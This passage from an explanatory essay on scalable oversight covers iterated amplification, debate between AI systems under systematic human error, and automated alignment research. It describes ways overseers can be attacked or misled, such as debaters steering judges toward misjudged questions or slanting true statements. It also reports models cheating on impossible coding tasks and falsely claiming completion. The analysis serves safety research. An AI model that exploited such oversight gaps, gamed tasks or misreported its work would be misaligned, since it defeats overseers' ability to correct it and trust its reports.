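Saunders warns that people can easily become overconfident by mixing up the two designs. They may find iterated amplification plausible because they imagine overseers with plenty of time and information, then feel reassured that Christiano thinks it could work. But Christiano considered the low-bandwidth version the most likely to work. Once Saunders understood this, he became more nervous about the whole approach.

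A participant in the discussion of Saunders's comparison suggested that a high-bandwidth group could design the rules for a low-bandwidth one, then stop before it had handled enough inputs for an attack to become likely. Saunders gave the example of a tree that usually fails at size 10²⁰ but not at 10¹⁵, which might be large enough to do the design work. Another participant objected that if an attack succeeded, the corrupted group could hide it in the rules, and the attack might then corrupt the people who checked them too.

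Later critics doubted that low-bandwidth systems could compete with AI systems built less cautiously. One alignment researcher thought they probably couldn't and preferred to filter out strange inputs. But a filter has to recognize attacks nobody has seen before, and one trained on the overseers' own judgements might fail on the same inputs that mislead them.

Christiano agrees that competition matters. In a reply printed in Yudkowsky's critique *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), he says that an approach ten times slower than its rivals would be "almost totally doomed". The tree of overseers can still be slow, because developers run only a small part of it at any time and the trained assistant works without it. Low-bandwidth oversight has a more serious problem, which is that an assistant that learns only from what people can do in ten-word pieces may never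 become very capable.

### Can good members make a bad group?

Even if no input can corrupt any member, the fifth condition may fail if the overseers don't understand what the whole tree is doing, because then they can't make it do what they think is right. Yudkowsky calls such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and compares it to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows instructions for manipulating symbols, and the room as a whole gives sensible replies in Chinese. If the room ordered a meal, the person inside could not make it order the food they liked.

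He illustrates the objection with people who each work for one day, starting with only arithmetic but able to learn algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a calculus-based method of training neural networks. If they managed it by following steps that none of them understood, their good intentions would not influence how the system used the invention.

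Christiano replies that he never meant to argue that a system is safe just because its parts are. In his view, a system becomes unsafe only when something in it selects for harmful behaviour. He therefore wants to start with people who don't select for it, combine them in ways that don't introduce such selection, and repeat the process. He agrees with Yudkowsky that well-meaning people in the system could still carry out a harmful search without realizing it, as the workers did when they planned to cancel Amina's piano lessons.

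Selection can also happen without anyone setting up a search. Suppose overseers copy the style of answers that their colleagues accept without question. If colleagues more often accept answers full of factual claims, that style will spread, whether or not the claims are true. Eventually most answers may be hard to question, although no overseer wanted that. Christiano thinks applying security and reliability amplification to whole groups could probably deal with this kind of selection.

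An attacker might also exploit the group without attacking any of its members. One commentator compared this to return-oriented programming, a hacking technique that makes a program run only legitimate fragments of its own code, but in a harmful order. Similarly, each overseer's answer might be legitimate while the sequence of answers causes harm, so testing all 10⁸ inputs on individual overseers would not reveal the attack.

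Christiano wanted to settle the disagreement by experiment. He expected that within one or two years there would be good demonstrations of people splitting up difficult technical work. When a reader asked about these demonstrations two years later, he said they had probably not appeared and that progress was much slower than he had hoped.

Who is right may depend on the size of the pieces. Another reader thought 100,000 scientists working for a week each could probably do what one scientist does in a year, because a week is long enough to learn what the others have found. With ten minutes each, they would have to follow steps they didn't understand, as Yudkowsky fears. Christiano was more optimistic, but could imagine having similar doubts about people who each receive less than 100 bits of information. Both sizes in Saunders's table are below 100 bits, since 10³⁰ possible inputs amount to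 just under that.

A third reader pointed out that companies also achieve things no single employee could. They usually don't act wildly against their executives' wishes, because the executives have a fair idea of the whole picture. Under low-bandwidth oversight, no overseer has that view. A team could let a few people follow complete trees if it kept their answers out of the tree and the training data. If these people could raise an alarm but not approve anything, an attack on them might hide a problem or cause a false alarm, but could not spread to the other overseers.

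## What if all the overseers are wrong in the same way?

People who follow complete trees can raise an alarm only about problems they recognize. If all overseers share a mistaken belief, they will approve the answers that rest on it, and voting won't remove the error. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looks for a way to get safe answers even when nobody knows which human beliefs are mistaken.

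Irving works at the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies debate between AI systems. The institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) had limited the problem by excluding value judgements and covering only questions about AI research on which people were likely to have less systematic bias. It would therefore not cover whether a transit design treats night-shift workers fairly.

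### Mistakes in unknown places

Irving imagines a procedure for answering a question, typically a tree in which people answer simple questions at the ends of the branches. The procedure is too long to run in full, so two AI systems debate the answer and people settle only a few disputed points. The debate is safe only if the full procedure would have given a safe answer.

He calls the people who answer H. The procedure can correct their random errors by asking a question several times, but it can avoid their systematic errors only by reaching its conclusion through other questions. Irving thinks this is a lot to ask of it. He therefore looks for an assumption about people that is weaker than "always right" but still strong enough to build on:

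H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a distribution µ.

The distribution µ specifies how likely each question is to come up. If ε is 1% and all questions are equally likely, people may be wrong about one question in a hundred, and nobody has to know which. If a team does know about a mistake, such as a handbook that lists last year's tax rate, the team can deal with it separately.

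### Letting the sceptic overwrite answers

In Irving's version of debate, one AI system argues for a claim and a second, the sceptic, tries to defeat it. The sceptic may choose a set of questions that makes up no more than a fraction ε of µ and replace people's answers to them with any others.

Suppose people only ever ask five questions, all equally likely, and ε is 20%, so the sceptic can overwrite one answer. The claim is that tram line A would serve night-shift workers better than line B because it wins most of five comparisons. Overseers answer that A runs later, costs less, stops nearer the hospital and has shorter waits, but that B has better-lit stops, so A leads by 4 to 1. Whichever answer the sceptic overwrites, A still leads by at least 3 to 2, and the claim stands. If A had led by only 3 to 2, the sceptic could have defeated the claim by reversing one answer.

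If the overseers are wrong about one comparison, the sceptic could have replaced their answer with the right one. A claim that survives every change the sceptic could make also survives this correction, so it would still win if the overseers had made no mistake. The sceptic doesn't have to know where the mistake is, because it can use any change that defeats the claim.

The drawback is that some true claims will fail, since line A might really be better by 3 to 2. The example also leaves out the question of whether counting comparisons is a fair way to decide. If overseers have to answer that too, there are six questions, and the sceptic can still overwrite one. It will overwrite the new one and win, however far ahead A is. An argument that depends on any single answer is therefore safe only if the sceptic can't overwrite that answer.

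The guarantee assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, but a real sceptic might overlook the change that would defeat a claim. With millions of possible questions, the sceptic also couldn't write out its whole list of changes. Irving suggests saving a copy of the sceptic at the start of the debate. The developers would ask the copy whether to overwrite each answer, and reset it every time so that it couldn't change its policy between questions. They would also test it on a sample of questions from µ to check that it didn't overwrite too many answers. But the copy would have to work out in advance where the claim was vulnerable, which could be very hard. Irving doesn't know how to let it decide gradually, because different branches of the tree may ask overlapping questions.

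### How rare mistakes become common

Irving sees a serious difficulty in choosing µ. It could describe either the ordinary questions people receive or the induced questions, which debaters learn to ask during training. People might rarely be wrong about ordinary questions but often wrong about induced ones.

Suppose people misjudge 1% of ordinary questions, mainly because they undervalue the interests of night-shift workers. A debater defending the worse transit design will win more often if it turns every dispute into one about night-shift workers, so it will learn to do that in training. The table shows the effect of the debater asking the misjudged questions more often relative to the others.

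| Increase in how often the debater asks misjudged questions | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 100 times | 50% |
| 150 times | 60% |
| 1,000 times | 91% |

At 150 times, the misjudged questions have a weight of 150 and the others a weight of 99, so 150/249 of the answers, or about 60%, are wrong. This takes just over 7 bits of selection on the measure Christiano uses for attacks, far less than the 20 bits in the earlier example.

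The overwriting rule can't easily make up for this. Suppose the developers let the sceptic overwrite 1% of the induced questions. They can at least identify the induced questions by observing the trained debaters, whereas nobody has a complete list of ordinary questions. But if a debate uses 1,000 questions and people answer 600 of them wrongly, the sceptic can correct only 10.

The developers might instead let the sceptic overwrite the answers to any 1% of ordinary questions, wherever those questions come up. The sceptic could then correct all 600 wrong answers, because they belong to the 1% that people misjudge. But it could also choose a different 1%. If a sound argument about an unusual subject uses 1,000 questions that together make up less than 1% of ordinary ones, the sceptic can overwrite every answer and so defeat any claim that depends on them. The rule would be safe on such subjects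 only because it would reject every claim, including the sound ones.

### Which claims would survive?

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked what kinds of question have an argument that survives this rule. He offered a pessimistic analogy, though he wasn't sure how relevant it was. In the analogy, an oracle replaces the overseers. It can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, which no general method can do. The debate is about one program. The sceptic can overwrite all the oracle's answers that bear on that program, because they are a tiny fraction of its answers about all possible programs. The other debater will probably lose unless it can prove its claim without the oracle.

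Dai asked whether the sceptic gets to choose its questions after hearing the claim. In Irving's procedure, the developers save the copy of the sceptic after the debate's question is known, so the sceptic apparently does. Irving's reply did not address the analogy.

Claims that rest on very common questions should do better. If "Is 40 more than 30?" makes up more than a fraction ε of all questions, the sceptic can't overwrite its answer. Low-bandwidth oversight might help because it reuses a limited set of small questions. But even with only 100 million possible questions, all equally likely, an ε of 1% would let the sceptic overwrite the answers to a million of them. The rule probably needs an ε far below 1% to be useful, and people would then have to be wrong that rarely.

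### Measuring mistakes without an answer key

Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when, for many important questions, there are no correct answers to check people's answers against. Irving suggested two approaches.

The first is to compare overseers with a team that has more time, people and expertise. Irving said that this requires knowing µ, which is hard, and gives only "some purchase" on ε. The estimate can easily be too low. Suppose overseers are wrong about 3% of questions, and the team gets two-thirds of those right but makes the same mistakes on the rest. The comparison will show an error rate of only 2%.

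The measurement would also take one person about six years of work. As in the trials of a manual, ruling out a rate of one disagreement in 1,000 takes about 3,000 questions, at four hours each. Further training could change which questions the debaters ask, so the developers might have to repeat the measurement after every round of training.

Extra time and expertise may also make no difference if the experts share the mistake. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. In 1880, a panel of leading physicists given a year to consider the question would probably have reached the same conclusion as a colleague given 15 minutes. Physicists gave up the belief only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special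 relativity in 1905.

Irving also suggests raising ε until the system stops making progress on some useful task, then reducing it a little. He admits that this "isn't amazing". It would show the strictest standard that still allows useful work, but not how often people are wrong. If useful work stops when ε reaches 0.5% and the developers settle on 0.4%, the rule protects them when people are wrong about 0.1% of questions, but not when people are wrong about 2%. The developers would see the same results in either case. Someone would also have to decide what counts as progress, and in Irving's example, AI safety research, the people judging it may share the mistakes that the rule is supposed to guard against.

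Together, the two suggestions could sometimes show that the assumption is false, but neither can show that it is true. If the comparison reveals an error rate of 2% and the developers can tolerate an ε of at most 0.4%, they know that the rule doesn't protect them on that subject.

Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Irving's post, thought a much more complex theory of human error was needed. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. A team could measure ε separately for rested and tired overseers, but it can't sample mistakes that a future system will learn to provoke.

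### What later theory assumes

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, develop a related idea in which a single AI system proves its claim to a checker. This is meant to avoid relying on two equally able debaters, one of them truthful. Their method works for calculations that are robust, meaning that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change. A dishonest system then has to falsify more than that fraction to change the result, so the checker can catch it by testing a sample. If ε is 1%, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer.

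But if the result depends on every answer being right, one false answer is enough to make it wrong. If one of 10,000 answers is false, 300 random checks would find it only 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind can work for every calculation.

In this work, ε is a share of the answers used in one calculation, so it doesn't depend on what counts as an ordinary question. But the checker only tests whether the system has reported people's answers correctly, so it will pass a mistake that people really make. A robust task can tolerate such mistakes if they and any undetected false answers together make up no more than ε of the answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote, but these methods may do little about mistakes that everyone makes.

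*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes the broader criticism that formal analyses of debate and of single-system methods treat human judgements "as defining what is correct". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) both represent human judgement as a fixed function that answers each question yes or no. A method can meet those two papers' standards even if the people it consults are wrong. Irving's post, unusually, allows for wrong answers, but he has no complete method for realistic debaters.

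Overseers can also be misled without answering anything wrongly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win with many different sets of true statements, and can choose the set that influences what the judge believes about something else. For example, a debater could prove which tram line costs less using only figures that make one contractor look dishonest. In their mathematical model, each round may reveal very little about the other subject, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for a persistent slant across rounds, which reduces the problem but makes more work for the checker. Measuring ε would not reveal the slant, because every answer could be correct.

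### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to show that the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this could go badly wrong even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work.

One reason is that training rewards work that reviewers approve, so it removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the ones they don't. Suppose an untrained agent makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 answers. Reviewers always catch 950 of them and never catch the other 50, which are too convincing. Training then removes 900 of the mistakes they catch. The reviewers see their count fall from 950 to 50, which looks like excellent progress, but the 50 convincing mistakes remain. If any one of those is enough to ruin the final answer, a tree of 1,111 nodes fails about 43% of the time both before and after training.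 Training could even raise the failure rate if it makes convincing mistakes more common.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

The argument that some mistakes go undetected is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. But they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, and people did catch these failures. Unnoticed errors probably can't be counted directly, so the lack of a count is weak evidence either way.

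### Ten studies that share an assumption

Overseers can also all make the same mistake when they combine answers that are each correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten studies, each giving some evidence that a new AI model has no hidden goals. If the studies share an assumption and nobody notices, people will be far too confident in the overall conclusion.

Suppose a developer starts by thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a hidden goal. Ten studies then each produce a result that is twice as likely if the model has no hidden goal. If the studies are independent, the ten results together are 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely if the model has no hidden goal, so the chance that it has one falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this theory is wrong, in which case a model with a hidden goal would produce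 the same results as one without. The chance of a hidden goal is then about 9%, and a hundred more studies based on the same theory would barely reduce it.

An overseer who receives ten reassuring subanswers has the same problem. A manual could require each subanswer to list its assumptions, but people may not realize they are making an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods, including iterated amplification, have no satisfactory way to combine answers whose errors are related. An AI agent would simplify the task by choosing a few key studies, but people would then have to trust its choice.

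Bowkis and colleagues also consider better selection and training of judges, better software for reviewers, and the Delphi method, but call these "likely to be insufficient" because human judgement is fundamentally limited. They have not tested this, but the forecasting tournaments offer some support. A training course there reduced random error but hardly changed bias. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting up a question is useful if people can judge each part more easily than the whole, though they don't know how often that is true of safety research.

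### Looking for mistakes that experts share

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, using the experts' answers as the standard. They also suggest using research projects that people completed after an AI model's training data ends, so the outcome is known but the model hasn't learned it. In a third test, one group uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another group tries to find them with an agent's help.

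Tests with experts, much like Irving's comparison with a better-resourced team, can reveal mistakes that only non-experts make. Completed projects can reveal mistakes that experts shared at the start and later corrected. None of these tests would reveal a mistake that experts still make.

Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about some kinds of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that much safety research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He thinks they may do worse with conceptual research, where they can often do little more than think about an argument. By this reasoning, overseers should be more reliable at judging an experiment that tests whether an assistant hides spending from Amina than at judging a theory of when hiding something from her is wrong.

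Science has often corrected shared mistakes because reality eventually contradicted them. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a member of the AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that safety research may lack a safe way to get such feedback. Nobody can release a dangerous system just to test a theory about it. One reader of the note was less worried, because AI has so far improved quickly but in small steps. If that continues, a mistaken theory might cause a minor failure before it causes a disaster. But a shared mistake such as undervaluing night-shift workers may never cause a visible failure.
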